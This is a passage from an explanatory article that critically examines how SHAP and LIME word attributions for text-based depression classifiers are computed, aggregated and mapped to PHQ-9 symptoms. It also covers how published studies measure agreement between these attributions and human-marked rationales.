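Even the quadratic number of runs may exceed the user's limit. The software then stops before it reaches the bottom of the tree, and the tokens in each undivided phrase share its score equally. SHAP's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* includes a film review that uses the word "good" twice. One "good" stands alone with a score of 1.42. The other belongs to the undivided phrase "it is to good", which scores 1.45, so "it", "is", "to" and "good" get 0.36 each. In the extracted token scores, "to" therefore appears to matter as much as the "good" beside it. According to SHAP's *Partition explainer* page in an older version of the documentation, the Partition explainer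 gives the same answer as an exact calculation on the same tree if the number of runs is unlimited.

### What replaces a missing word

Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the classifier's expected output given the words in S. For "sleep", that would mean averaging the output over all posts that contain "sleep", weighted by how common each post is. Nobody can do this for BERT, so SHAP's text masker instead replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, the placeholder that BERT learned to fill in during its original training, or with "..." if the tokenizer has no mask token. It makes one masked copy of the post for each set of words, without averaging.

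The placeholder can greatly change the result. In the film review tutorial, the classifier gives "I like this movie." a log-odds of 5.16 for "positive". Replacing "like this" with two mask tokens lowers the log-odds to 0.60, while replacing it with a single "..." lowers them only to 4.22. The two words together therefore add 4.56 to the log-odds when measured with mask tokens, but only 0.94 when measured with "...".

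For text, the baseline is the classifier's output when every token is masked with a placeholder, and SHAP measures all the scores from it. People often misread it as the average prediction, or even as the rate of depression in the data. The baseline also differs from post to post. In SHAP's *Emotion classification multiclass example*, a BERT model gives fully masked versions of three posts sadness probabilities of 0.132, 0.144 and 0.153.

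A different baseline shifts every score. Suppose the classifier gave the empty version of the three-word post a probability of 0.40 instead of 0.10, and the other seven probabilities stayed the same. Each word would lose 0.10, so "sleep" would fall from 0.133 to 0.033. Changing the placeholder could well cause a shift like this. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) measured a language model's output for inputs made up only of placeholders. At a length of 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for mask tokens and 1.12 for padding tokens, which normally fill up short texts.

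Replacing hidden words with plausible ones would avoid these odd inputs. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) studied a method that fills each gap with BERT's guesses, but this method always gives a highly predictable word a score near zero, however much the classifier relies on it. In "I lie in bed for hours and can't fall asleep", BERT would probably put "asleep" back, so the text would hardly change. For LIME, however, Pham and colleagues found that more natural copies consistently improved accuracy on several tests.

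Classifiers that use word counts or TF-IDF values usually take their baseline from a background dataset instead. For a linear model, a word's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value in this post and its average value in the dataset. If "hopeless" has a coefficient of 2.0 and an average TF-IDF value of 0.05, its score in a post that doesn't contain it is 2.0 × (0 − 0.05) = −0.10. In SHAP's own example on film reviews, absent words are sometimes as important as present ones. This does not break the missingness property, because the software treats a TF-IDF value of zero as information about the post.

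Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would have to choose between two definitions of a word's absence. They can replace the hidden words regardless of the others, or average over realistic texts that contain the visible ones. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same Shapley values only if the features are independent, which words never are. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the word "therapist". If "session" often appears alongside "therapist", the expected output is higher for posts that contain "session", so the second definition gives "session" some credit, while the first gives it none. Researchers can argue for the first definition if they want to explain the classifier, and for the second if they want to know what information the words carry.

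### The scale and the unit

SHAP can divide either a probability or its log-odds among the words. For the three-word post, the shares are almost the same either way. "Worthless" gets 55% of the total in probability and 54% in log-odds, because none of the eight probabilities is close to 0 or 1.

When a prediction is confident, the relative sizes of the SHAP values can depend on whether they are computed in probability or log-odds, because probability flattens out near 0 and 1. The emotion tutorial includes a post whose writer goes from "feeling so hopeless" to "so damned hopeful" around someone who cares. BERT gives it a probability of 0.995 for sadness. In probability, "hopeless" scores 0.599 and "hopeful" −0.045, so the first is about 13 times as large in magnitude. In log-odds they score 5.91 and −1.30, and the first is less than 5 times as large. A clinician who saw only the probability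 version could easily conclude that the hopeful half of the post had no effect on the prediction.

The ranking of the words can also change between probability and log-odds. In one of the film reviews, "Worth" has the largest score by absolute value in probability, at 0.164, and "but" gets −0.114. In log-odds, "but" has the largest, at −1.74, and "Worth" gets 1.25. SHAP's tutorial recommends log-odds, on the grounds that effects add more naturally there. The scores add up to the output on either scale, so local accuracy is not a reason to choose one over the other.

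BERT can split a word into several tokens, so token scores have to be combined to show how much each word contributed. *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) adds up the scores of the tokens in each word, which preserves the total, whereas averaging them would break local accuracy. *From Black-Box to Clinical Insight* (2026) also maps token scores back to words, for a classifier that detects cognitive impairment from speech.

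Adding up scores afterwards can give a different result from treating the larger unit as one player from the start. In the three-word post, the Shapley values of "can't" and "sleep" add up to 0.317. If SHAP treats "can't sleep" as a single unit, the phrase gets 0.325 and "worthless" gets 0.375. The gap grows when the classifier responds to a combination but barely to its parts, as it might with the fragments of a drug name. Phrases are also often a more sensible unit for matching words to symptoms, since "can't sleep" refers to a PHQ-9 item and "can't" alone does not.

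### From single posts to global rankings

Papers on depression classifiers often show a bar chart of the most important words in the whole dataset. To make one with SHAP, a researcher computes the scores for each post and averages each word's scores across posts, because SHAP has no separate method for producing the chart from a text classifier.

*Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025), an education study, used the Partition explainer on a BERT model that classified students' utterances. It averaged each word's scores across the utterances and, for each class, listed the 20 words whose averages were furthest from zero.

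This average is one of several reasonable choices. The table shows invented scores for three words in a set of posts (sertraline is an antidepressant).

| Word | Posts with the word | Score in those posts | Average score | Average size, ignoring the sign | Total size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sertraline | 2 | +0.60 in both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.2 |
| worthless | 40 | +0.35 in all | 0.35 | 0.35 | 14 |
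| tired | 400 | +0.20 in half, −0.20 in half | 0.00 | 0.20 | 80 |

"Sertraline" ranks first by average score and "tired" ranks last, but the order reverses when words are ranked by the total size of their scores. "Tired" affects the prediction in 400 posts, perhaps raising it in "tired of everything" and lowering it in "tired after a great run", yet it would never appear in a chart of average scores, which "sertraline" tops because of two posts.

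Real classifiers produce cancellation on this scale. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) applied Partition SHAP to a model that detects dementia from transcripts. The mean score was −0.0015, while the mean absolute score was 0.0724, nearly 50 times larger. Forms of the same word also differed in sign. On average, "dry" pushed the prediction towards dementia and "drying" pushed it away, and "reach" and "reaching" differed in the same way. Those averages would be hard to explain to a clinician as facts about language and dementia.

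A second attribution method, Integrated Gradients, gave high weight to similar categories of cues in that study, but the two methods agreed only moderately on individual words. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A ranked list of depression words from a single method is therefore weak evidence of their exact order of importance, but somewhat better evidence of the kinds of words that influence the classifier.

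Averaging also removes each word's context. A high average for "sleep" could come from a classifier that detects insomnia or from one that reacts to any mention of sleep.

With more than two classes, each word has a separate score for each class. In the emotion tutorial, "hopeless" scores 0.599 for sadness and −0.377 for joy. In *Explainable Text-Based Depression and Suicide Risk Prediction from Social Media*, Rehman, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) trained a BERT-based model to classify posts as neutral, depressed or suicidal. It was 93.1% accurate, and they used SHAP and LIME to explain both single predictions and the model as a whole. A global ranking of words for such a model is only interpretable if it names the class, because a word that separates depressed posts from neutral ones may not separate them from suicidal ones. Rehman and colleagues describe the highlighted words as crucial for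 clinical validation and trust, but they did not run an experiment with people using them.

### What a fair division leaves open

Lundberg and Lee argue for SHAP partly because its scores match human intuition. In one of their experiments, 30 people read about a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only one of fever and cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither. They then divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. The most common answer agreed with SHAP much better than with LIME.

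The Shapley calculation gives each symptom a score of 1, the average of the 5 it adds when it arrives first and the 3 it subtracts when it arrives second. That seems a fair way to divide the total of 2. But curing either the cough or the fever would raise the sickness score from 2 to 5, while someone who took the positive scores as a forecast would expect it to fall. The experiment shows that people agree with SHAP about how to share credit, but sharing credit is different from predicting what a model will do when the input changes.

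Redundant words cause a milder version of the same problem. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) gives the example of two words that raise the output by 2, whether one or both are present. Each word gets a Shapley value of 1, yet removing either one from the full text changes nothing. This is likely to be common in depressed writers' posts because they repeat themselves. If a post contains both "worthless" and "a failure", a researcher who masks one and sees no change has not proved that its SHAP score was wrong.

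Local accuracy, missingness and consistency also hold for the exact Shapley values of any classifier, even a network with random weights. If a classifier relies on the word "therapist", SHAP will correctly give that word a large share of the output.

The scores don't identify causes in the person's life either. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attributions describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. A score of 0.383 for "worthless" means that adding the word raised this classifier's probability by 0.383 on average when the words of the post were added in different orders. The word might raise the probability just as much in "my old car is worthless", where it has nothing to do with how the writer feels about themselves.

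## Matching highlighted words to PHQ-9 symptoms

SHAP and LIME score words, while the PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms. Before a researcher can report that a classifier relies on those symptoms, someone has to decide which words count as evidence for which symptom. Neither the classifier nor SHAP or LIME provides this mapping, but it can change the reported result more than the choice between SHAP and LIME does.

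A simple measure makes the effect visible. The symptom share of an item is the part of the total attribution that falls on the words assigned to it:

symptom share = (sum of the scores of the item's words) / (sum of the scores of all words)

In the invented post "Can't sleep, worthless", the Shapley values are 0.183 for "can't", 0.133 for "sleep" and 0.383 for "worthless", which add up to 0.70. The table shows PHQ-9 item 3's share (sleeping badly or too much) under four mappings of words to symptoms.

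| Mapping to item 3 | Score for item 3 | Symptom share |
|---|---|---|
| The word list has "insomnia" but not "sleep" | 0 | 0% |
| The word list has "sleep" | 0.133 | 19% |
| The list has "can't sleep", and the researcher adds the two word scores | 0.317 | 45% |
| SHAP treats "can't sleep" as one feature | 0.325 | 46% |

Every row uses the same classifier, and the first three rows also use the same Shapley values. Switching from SHAP to LIME at its default settings would only raise the second row from 19% to about 24%.

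With only "sleep" on the list, worthlessness (item 6) has a 55% share and looks almost three times as important as sleep. With "can't sleep" as one feature, the split is 54% to 46%. Researchers who group that phrase need to group others by the same rule. If they join "can't sleep" but leave "my therapist" as two words, small words like "can't" count towards symptoms, but small words elsewhere in the post are not counted.

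The share should also be compared with a baseline, because a long word list receives more attribution than a short one. "Sleep" is one of three words in the post, so a word picked at random would have an average share of 33%. The share for "sleep" is 19%, which is below this baseline.

### Four ways to assign words to symptoms

In the least formal method, researchers look at some highlighted posts and judge whether the words resemble symptoms. They report the result in a sentence, usually without counting the posts in which the highlights made no sense. One reader's judgement can also be inconsistent. For *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, 2026), the first author used a written codebook to label 150 tweets for the nine DSM-5 symptoms, without seeing a language model's labels. The author and the model disagreed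 71 times. On a second look, the author sided with the model in 47 cases, kept the original label in 17 and chose a new one in 7.

A word list uses the same rule for every post to match each scored word to a PHQ-9 item number or to nothing. *Semi-Supervised Approach to Monitoring Clinical Depressive Symptoms in Social Media* (2017) used a lexicon of PHQ-9 terms to guide a search for related words in tweets. *Explainable Depression Detection with Multi-Modalities Using a Hybrid Deep Learning Model* (2020) started from seed keywords for nine symptoms and extended them with word embeddings, which represent words used in similar contexts as nearby vectors. Opposites often appear in similar contexts, so a seed such as "sad" can bring in "happy" unless someone checks the extended list.

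*Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) uses patterns for each PHQ-9 item, such as "can't sleep" for item 3. It treats posts that contain "sleep" but match no pattern as examples without the symptom. By that rule, the 19% in the table rests on a word that is not evidence of the symptom. One of the paper's examples of lost interest contains the line "I can't do more than sleep, eat, and watch tv". Matching single words would assign "sleep" to item 3 and "eat" to item 5, and miss the lost interest.

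Embedding similarity needs no list. A model turns the highlighted phrase p and the text of a questionnaire item q into vectors f(p) and f(q), and the researcher measures the angle between them:

s(p, q) = cos(f(p), f(q))

The formula gives every item a score, close to 1 when the phrase and the item are alike. Every phrase therefore has a nearest item, even "my therapist", so the researcher has to choose a cut-off below which a phrase matches nothing. *Navigating through the hidden embedding space* (2025) uses this formula to pick out the posts most relevant to each of the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory. A language model then reads those posts and scores the item. Mapping highlights by similarity alone skips that second step. Similarity mostly captures the subject of a text, so "I sleep well these days" is close to an item about sleep even though it doesn't describe a symptom.

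For some purposes, it is fine to match words to a symptom without checking whether the writer has it. *Strategies to Harness the Transformers' Potential* (2023) describes an entry to a competition that counted a sentence as relevant if it gave information about the writer's condition related to the symptom, so "I sleep well" would count for sleep problems. The entry compared the verbs, nouns and adjectives of each text with those of the symptoms, which left out adverbs such as "not" and "never".

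The fourth option is a second classifier, trained on sentences that experts have labelled with symptoms. It reads a whole sentence, so it can use context that a list ignores, and outputs a probability for each symptom. These classifiers still make many mistakes. In *ReDSM5*, a fine-tuned BERT reached an F1 score of 0.51 with all labels pooled, and 0.36 when each symptom counted equally. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (how many of the assigned labels are right) with recall (how many of the true labels the model finds). Errors in the training labels also carry over to the classifier. The mental health professional who relabelled the PRIMATE posts for *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why* found many false positives among the original labels for lost interest or pleasure.

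Rizwan and colleagues trained MentalRoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa with extra training on mental health forums, on 1,379 ReDSM5 sentences, all of which expressed a symptom. It scored about 0.93 on similar held-out sentences. On Twitter, it gave high symptom scores to many tweets with no symptom language, because it had only learned to tell symptoms apart. Even with a filter in front of it, 87–91% of the tweets the system flagged contained no symptom. A better filter and stricter thresholds raised precision to between 0.48 and 0.59. Lists of highlighted words are full of words like "today" and "therapist", and a symptom classifier trained this way would probably assign symptoms to those too.

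A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a prompt that tells the model to mark each PHQ-9 symptom in a post as present, absent or unclear, and to quote the exact words that serve as evidence. A researcher could add up the SHAP scores of the quoted words to get a symptom share based on the meaning of the sentence. The prompt reserves "unclear" for symptoms the post does not mention, whereas a symptom without highlights in a highlight map may be one the writer denied, one the writer did not mention, or one the classifier ignored.

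### Negation, exaggeration and frequency

Nguyen and colleagues list the four most common reasons their patterns produce false matches. The post may be cheerful overall, the symptom may be hypothetical ("if I can't sleep, I read"), the symptom may be somebody else's ("my sister can't sleep"), or a negation may precede it.

Negation is a particular problem when matching attribution scores to symptoms. Suppose a classifier handles "I never feel worthless" correctly, and SHAP gives "worthless" +0.30, "never" −0.25 and the other words 0. The total is 0.05, so the symptom share of item 6 is 0.30 / 0.05, or 600%. Researchers can avoid shares above 100% by ignoring the signs, which gives 0.30 / 0.55, or 55%. But "worthless" has the same share in "Can't sleep, worthless", where the writer does feel worthless. The mapping can therefore count a symptom that the writer denied, even when the classifier's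 prediction and the SHAP explanation are both correct.

Figurative language causes similar errors. "That finale killed me" contains "killed", which belongs on any word list for item 9. Rizwan and colleagues instructed their language-model filter to exclude idioms, reactions to entertainment and statements about other people, because a single label could not express those conditions.

Even a perfect match between highlighted words and PHQ-9 items would leave out how often each symptom occurs, which the PHQ-9 measures. No formula converts an attribution of 0.325 for "can't sleep" into an answer of 1, 2 or 3. Some writers do say how often and for how long, as in "can't sleep, every night since March", but a word list for item 3, the sleep item, picks up only "can't sleep". That phrase also doesn't show impairment, such as missed work.

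Using a person's whole posting history does not easily solve this. In pilot experiments, Nguyen and colleagues added up matched symptoms over two-week windows, the period the PHQ-9 covers, but the results got worse because many windows held too little data.

People also write about some symptoms far more than others. Among the ReDSM5 sentences that Rizwan and colleagues used, 364 expressed depressed mood, 48 a change in appetite and 35 psychomotor changes (item 8). Patients who fill in the PHQ-9 answer questions about all nine symptoms, so a classifier trained on posts has much less chance to learn about slowness and restlessness than a clinician with the form.

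### Pronouns and other markers outside the PHQ-9

Some words correlate with depression but match no PHQ-9 item. First-person singular pronouns are the best-studied case. *A Meta-Analysis of Correlations Between Depression and First Person Singular Pronoun Use* (Edwards and Holtzman, 2017) combined 21 correlations, many of them unpublished, from 3,758 people and found r = 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.16). Pronoun use therefore accounts for less than 2% of the variance in depression (r² ≈ 0.017).

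The link may not be specific to depression either. *Depression, negative emotionality, and self-referential language* (2019) pooled 4,754 participants from six laboratories and found r = 0.10. The correlation fell substantially once the researchers controlled for a general tendency towards negative emotion, and it was absent for possessives such as "my" and in impersonal writing. *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression* found no significant association between pronoun use and severity among Korean patients with bipolar disorder. The researchers suggest that their patients' existing diagnosis may have weakened the link, and note that Korean speakers often leave pronouns out.

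A correlation this small cannot justify a high score for "I" in a single post. In one of the Reddit collections that Nguyen and colleagues used, the depressed users came from r/depression and the controls from r/AskReddit. People tend to write about their own lives more in r/depression than in r/AskReddit, so "I" could help a classifier tell the forums apart even if the word had no connection with depression. Novikova and Shkaruta's DECK includes tests of how classifiers respond to pronouns.

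The way a person uses "I" may predict depression severity better than how often they use it. *Deep Representations of First-person Pronouns for Prediction of Depression Symptom Severity* (Ren, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2023) used messages that 94 therapy clients sent in the week before they filled in a PHQ-9 to predict whether they scored 10 or higher. Results were measured by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Counting first-person pronouns gave 0.40. MentalBERT's vectors for "I", which also carry information from the surrounding words, gave 0.62, against 0.51 for the summary vector that classifiers normally use. After fine-tuning, the figures were 0.68 and 0.64, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. A high attribution score for "I" could therefore reflect the pronoun itself or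 the way the sentence uses it, and the score does not separate the two.

Absolutist words such as "always" and "never" are another marker of depression, which Bauer, Gerczuk and colleagues (2026) connect with distorted thinking in *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*. "Never" can be a marker of depression in one sentence and negate a symptom in the next. *Towards Knowledge-based Mining of Mental Disorder Patterns from Textual Data* (2022) merges emotion words, absolutist words and depression-related terms into one lexicon. A match with such a lexicon supports the claim that a word has some link with depression, which is weaker than the claim that it expresses a PHQ-9 symptom.

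Any attribution given to "I" or "always" lowers the symptom share. A low share could therefore come from a classifier that uses genuine correlates of depression or from one that has learned how people write on a particular forum.

Some designs keep pronouns out of the explanation. *Detecting mental disorder on social media* (Belcastro, Cantini and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that outputs its own word weights and forces the weights of stopwords (very common words, which usually include "I" and "my") to practically zero. This makes the remaining highlights look more clinical. But it happens after a transformer has already mixed each word's vector with information from its neighbours, so "I" can still influence the prediction through the words around it without appearing in the explanation. ChatGPT then turns the weights into a short commentary, with instructions to add nothing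 that is not in them, so it should not restore the pronouns either.

### What published studies do

Reviews that count how many studies use SHAP and LIME can make the problem of matching highlighted words to symptoms look smaller than it is. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025) covers 20 studies of depression detection. Fourteen used SHAP and three used LIME, including one that used both. The review's text gives the share that used neither method as 10%, but its table lists four such studies, which is 20%.

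The review looked for four kinds of algorithm, and transformers were not among them. Its table lists no transformers, although the titles of two of the 20 studies mention language models or a transformer. One study used interviews and audio, and it applied neither SHAP nor LIME. Most of the data were health records, questionnaires, EEG and other physiological measurements. The columns in data like these often have clinical names already, so they don't have to be matched to symptoms the way a word like "can't" does. For example, Trelles and colleagues illustrate SHAP with a patient whose risk comes 35% from anhedonia and 20% from the severity of insomnia.

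For text, some papers do report results by symptom. *CHiRPE* (2026), a system for interviews about psychosis risk, includes symptom-level SHAP plots. Others claim clinical relevance with less evidence. In *Explainable AI-driven depression detection from social media*, Hameed, Nauman and colleagues (2025) applied LIME to 28 combinations of text features and classical classifiers, trained on tweets. According to their abstract, LIME highlighted markers "strongly aligned with established psychological research". They discuss five example tweets. In one, "snow" pushed the prediction towards depression, and in another "work", "desk" and "10am" did. The examples also include "sleep", "miss" and "sorry", which are easier to connect with low mood. Their discussion names first-person pronouns as a key cue, but the words they pick out from the five tweets include no first-person pronouns.

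The labels weaken the claim further. Hameed and colleagues labelled tweets as depressed if they contained words such as "sad", "cry" or "alone". If a classifier learned this rule perfectly, its highlights would agree with psychology because of the keywords the researchers chose. They acknowledge that the labels are noisy and suggest expert annotation for future work.

Rehman and colleagues (2026) conclude from their SHAP results that the classifier's decisions align with "psychologically relevant indicators". The highest-ranked features include the word "die", negative sentiment and a count of sadness words from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The sadness count's high rank shows that it was useful, but the researchers had supplied it as an input, and a count of sadness words would almost inevitably look psychological.

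Rehman and colleagues' other evidence is their own reading of example posts. For the post "I feel like I am slowly disappearing, and nothing feels real anymore", they interpret the explanation as showing emptiness and hopelessness. A clinician might instead see derealisation (the sense that the world is not real), which the PHQ-9 does not cover. The researchers leave validation by clinicians to future work.

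In *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned MentalRoBERTa on one post each from 7,818 Reddit users who reported a depression diagnosis and 7,816 controls. The model was 71% accurate. For every test post, they looked up the ten words with the highest attributions in the LIWC dictionary and counted how many fell into each category. In the depression model, 12.86% of these words belonged to "cognitive processes", 5.49% to "social processes" and 5.00% to "affective processes". At least three quarters belonged to none of the three.

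The published percentages come from AGRAD, a method based on the transformer's attention weights. Kerz and colleagues also ran LIME but put those results in a supplement because AGRAD showed clearer differences between their models. They link the cognitive words to rumination, a known sign of mental health conditions. LIWC's cognitive category covers words that express insight and certainty, so it does not match the PHQ-9 item on trouble concentrating, despite the similar name.

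Their method covers every test post, including those with puzzling highlights, and other researchers can repeat it. But the 12.86% is evidence that the model favours cognitive words only if it is higher than the proportion of such words in the posts. Words like "think" and "know" are common in anybody's writing, and some would appear among the top ten even if the scores were random.

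## Comparing attributions with words that people marked

A person reading a whole post notices idioms and negations that a word list misses. Researchers can therefore test an explanation's plausibility against the words an annotator marked instead of a list, but the result depends heavily on how they measure the overlap.

### Precision, recall and overlap

The earlier invented post has 18 words: "Can't sleep again, and I've lost all interest in the band. My therapist moved our session to Tuesday." Suppose an annotator marks the five words in "can't sleep" and "lost all interest", and an attribution method ranks "therapist" first, followed by "sleep", "session", "interest", "can't", "I've", "lost", "my", "Tuesday" and "band".

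The researcher has to decide how many of the top words count as the explanation. If H is the set of highlighted words and R the set of marked words, the usual measures are:

precision = |H ∩ R| / |H|

recall = |H ∩ R| / |R|

F1 = 2 |H ∩ R| / (|H| + |R|)

IoU (intersection over union) = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

| Words highlighted | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU | Marked phrases with at least one hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
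| Top 3 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 1 of 2 |
| Top 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 2 of 2 |
| Top 9 (all above the median score) | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 2 of 2 |
| Top 10 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 2 of 2 |

The same ranking can therefore score from 0.14 to a perfect 2 out of 2. F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so both measures rank two explanations of the same post in the same order, although F1 can look better: an IoU of 0.36 is an F1 of 0.53.

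Recall never falls as the researcher highlights more words, which matters a great deal for short texts. Ten words picked at random from this post would have an average recall of 0.56 and would include at least one marked word more than 99% of the time, so a rule that accepts any partial match would pass almost every random explanation. None of these measures is affected much by "therapist" being at the top of the list.

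One way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to compute precision and recall at every possible one and take the area under the resulting curve (AUPRC). *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) uses AUPRC as its main measure because annotators mark so few of the words. It also reports an overlap score with the cut-off at the median, which always highlights about half the text. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods, describes a different version of IoU, in which a highlighted span counts as correct only if its overlap with the marked span passes a threshold. Papers that report IoU may therefore have calculated different things.

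The cut-off also affects scores on real data. *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) reports an IoU between Integrated Gradients and human rationales of 0.21 with a fixed number of top words and 0.28 with a score threshold on a hate speech dataset. Attention weights agreed most closely with the annotators on that dataset, while LIME did best on a second one when the number of words was fixed.

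Some mental health studies instead use measures from research on machine-written text. ROUGE counts the words two texts share, and BLEU measures the precision of single words or longer sequences. *WellXplain* (2023), a study of wellness concepts in Reddit posts, compared LIME's words for MentalBERT, the BERT counterpart of MentalRoBERTa, with the spans people had marked. ROUGE recall was 0.75, precision was 0.41, and BLEU for pairs of neighbouring words was 0.15. A list of separate keywords rarely contains two neighbouring words from the post, so the low BLEU score mostly reflects the format of LIME's output.

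Agreement also depends on what the annotators were looking for. *Reliability Analysis of Psychological Concept Extraction and Classification in User-penned Text* (2024) studies low self-esteem, which is close to PHQ-9 item 6. Its annotators marked triggers, indicators and consequences separately. The words LIME highlighted for MentalBERT had a ROUGE score of 0.26 against the indicators, 0.08 against the triggers and 0.02 against the consequences.

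### LIME and the PHQ-9 on 105 tweets

In *Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks*, Zirikly and Dredze (2022) tested whether PHQ-9 symptoms could improve LIME's explanations of a depression classifier. They used D2S, a set of tweets that its creators had found by searching for depression-related terms and labelled with PHQ-9 symptoms. Twitter still had 2,132 of the depressive tweets and 5,698 control tweets.

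They trained three kinds of classifier on TF-IDF values: a logistic regression, a small neural network, and a multi-task network that predicted depression and the nine symptoms together. For the first two, they also trained nine separate symptom models. They chose these simple inputs over BERT to keep the explanations clean, so their results don't show how LIME behaves on a classifier that uses word order.

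Then they drew 105 depressive tweets from the test set. An annotator with experience in mental health research marked the terms that signalled depression. A second expert, with a degree in psychology, checked 25 of the tweets and could accept, modify or reject each explanation. They repeated this until the second expert accepted 85%, and the first annotator then redid the rest. Because the second expert saw the first one's marks, two people working separately would probably agree less often.

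The explanation consisted of the ten words that LIME scored highest. Zirikly and Dredze counted a full or partial match with a marked term as correct, reasoning that a clinician needs to see only part of a phrase. They did not count matches made up only of function words. To include symptoms in the explanation, they combined LIME's scores for the symptom predictions with its scores for the depression prediction and took the top ten words from the combined list.

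| Classifier | Recall, depression output only | Recall, symptoms added | Extra tweets | Recall, random models added instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.610 (64 tweets) | 0.629 (66 tweets) | 2 | 0.60 |
| Neural network | 0.267 (28 tweets) | 0.276 (29 tweets) | 1 | 0.24 |
| Multi-task network | 0.524 (55 tweets) | 0.533 (56 tweets) | 1 | 0.51 |

The paper gives only the recalls. The tweet counts are inferred, because each recall, with or without symptoms, equals a whole number of tweets out of 105. If Zirikly and Dredze counted this way, the improvement they report is one or two tweets per classifier, and a few different decisions by the annotator could have erased it.

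The last column is their control, because ten models might find more marked words than one, whatever the extra nine had learned. They trained nine models on random samples that matched the size and class balance of the symptom data. The first sample, for instance, had 237 depressive and 1,378 control tweets, because 237 of the 1,615 depressive training tweets had the label for lost interest. Adding these models lowered recall, which is decent evidence that extra models don't help by themselves. But the symptom models trained only on depressive tweets, while the random ones learned to separate depressive tweets from controls, so the symptom labels were not the only difference. The difference between adding symptom models and adding random ones is also only about two to four tweets.

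The larger gap in the table, between 0.267 for the plain network and 0.524 for the multi-task one, is weak evidence that training on symptoms helps, because the plain network failed as a classifier. It labelled every test tweet as depressed, so its precision of 0.249 is just the share of depressive tweets in the test set. Logistic regression beat both networks without any symptom training.

It is also doubtful that the multi-task network learned separate symptoms. Its reported recall for trouble concentrating is 0.49, but only six test tweets have that label, so recall could be 0.33 or 0.50 but not 0.49. The reported figures for all nine symptoms are close to those for depression, which suggests that the researchers may have scored every output against the depression label. The words LIME selected for the concentration output matched the words people marked in 54 of the 105 tweets, although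 only one of those tweets was about concentration.

The words people mark can leave out a symptom. In one of the paper's examples, a paraphrased tweet, the writer feels that existence is pointless and that everything hurts, can't sleep any more, and has stomach pain after eating. The annotator marked the first two statements but not the sleeplessness, which is PHQ-9 item 3, so a classifier that relied on "sleep" would get no credit for it.

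That tweet has about 25 distinct words, and three of the marked ones ("existence", "pointless" and "hurting") are clearly content words. Ten words chosen at random would include at least one of the three about 80% of the time. Zirikly and Dredze report no random-word baseline, and without one it is hard to judge whether 0.61 is good. The figure may also depend on how many tweets each classifier got right, since Zirikly and Dredze link the plain network's poor explanations to its poor predictions.

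Zirikly and Dredze acknowledge that the logistic regression and the plain network had separate models for the symptoms, so explanations of those models do not, strictly, explain the depression prediction. They argue that the extra words still direct a clinician's attention to relevant text. That may be a good reason to show the words to a clinician, but it doesn't explain why the classifier flagged the tweet. They add that their marks are only a proxy for what clinicians would find informative.

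### Written reasons and other kinds of marks

Some datasets record reasons as short passages from the post instead of single marked terms. *Explainable Causal Analysis of Mental Health on Social Media Data* (Saxena, Garg and Ansari, 2022) uses one called CAMS, in which annotators assigned each Reddit post a cause of the writer's distress and recorded the text that supported it. The causes were bias or abuse, jobs and careers, medication, relationships and alienation, with a sixth class for posts that gave no reason. Agreement between annotators was 61% by Fleiss' kappa, where 0% is chance level and 100% is perfect agreement.

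Saxena and colleagues used LIME and Integrated Gradients to explain four non-transformer neural networks, which classified 45% to 51% of the test posts correctly. They averaged the vectors of each method's top keywords and measured their cosine similarity with the annotators' reasons. LIME's keywords were closer to those reasons than Integrated Gradients' in 23 of the 24 combinations of network and class. They were closer in all 24 on a second measure, the distance that the words of one text would have to move to become those of the other.

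The average similarity of 81% is much less impressive than it sounds, because similarity was still 72% to 79% for posts with no reason, where Saxena and colleagues say the keywords may be random. Averaged word vectors for two pieces of ordinary English tend to be similar, so the useful range of the scale starts somewhere near those values.

The similarity is also a poor indicator of whether the classifier worked. One network had an F1 of 0.17 on bias or abuse, yet LIME's keywords for that class were 83% similar to the human reasons. Saxena and colleagues see the steady similarity across classes as support for the annotations, but the measure could just as well be too insensitive to reflect the classifier's failures.

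For transformers, there is more evidence on suicide risk than on depression. In *An Annotated Dataset for Explainable Interpersonal Risk Factors of Mental Disturbance* (Garg, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2023), a clinical psychologist trained three postgraduate students for eight hours. The students then marked spans in 3,522 Reddit posts that showed the writer felt isolated or felt like a burden to others. The researchers fine-tuned MentalBERT and compared its LIME and SHAP keywords with these spans.

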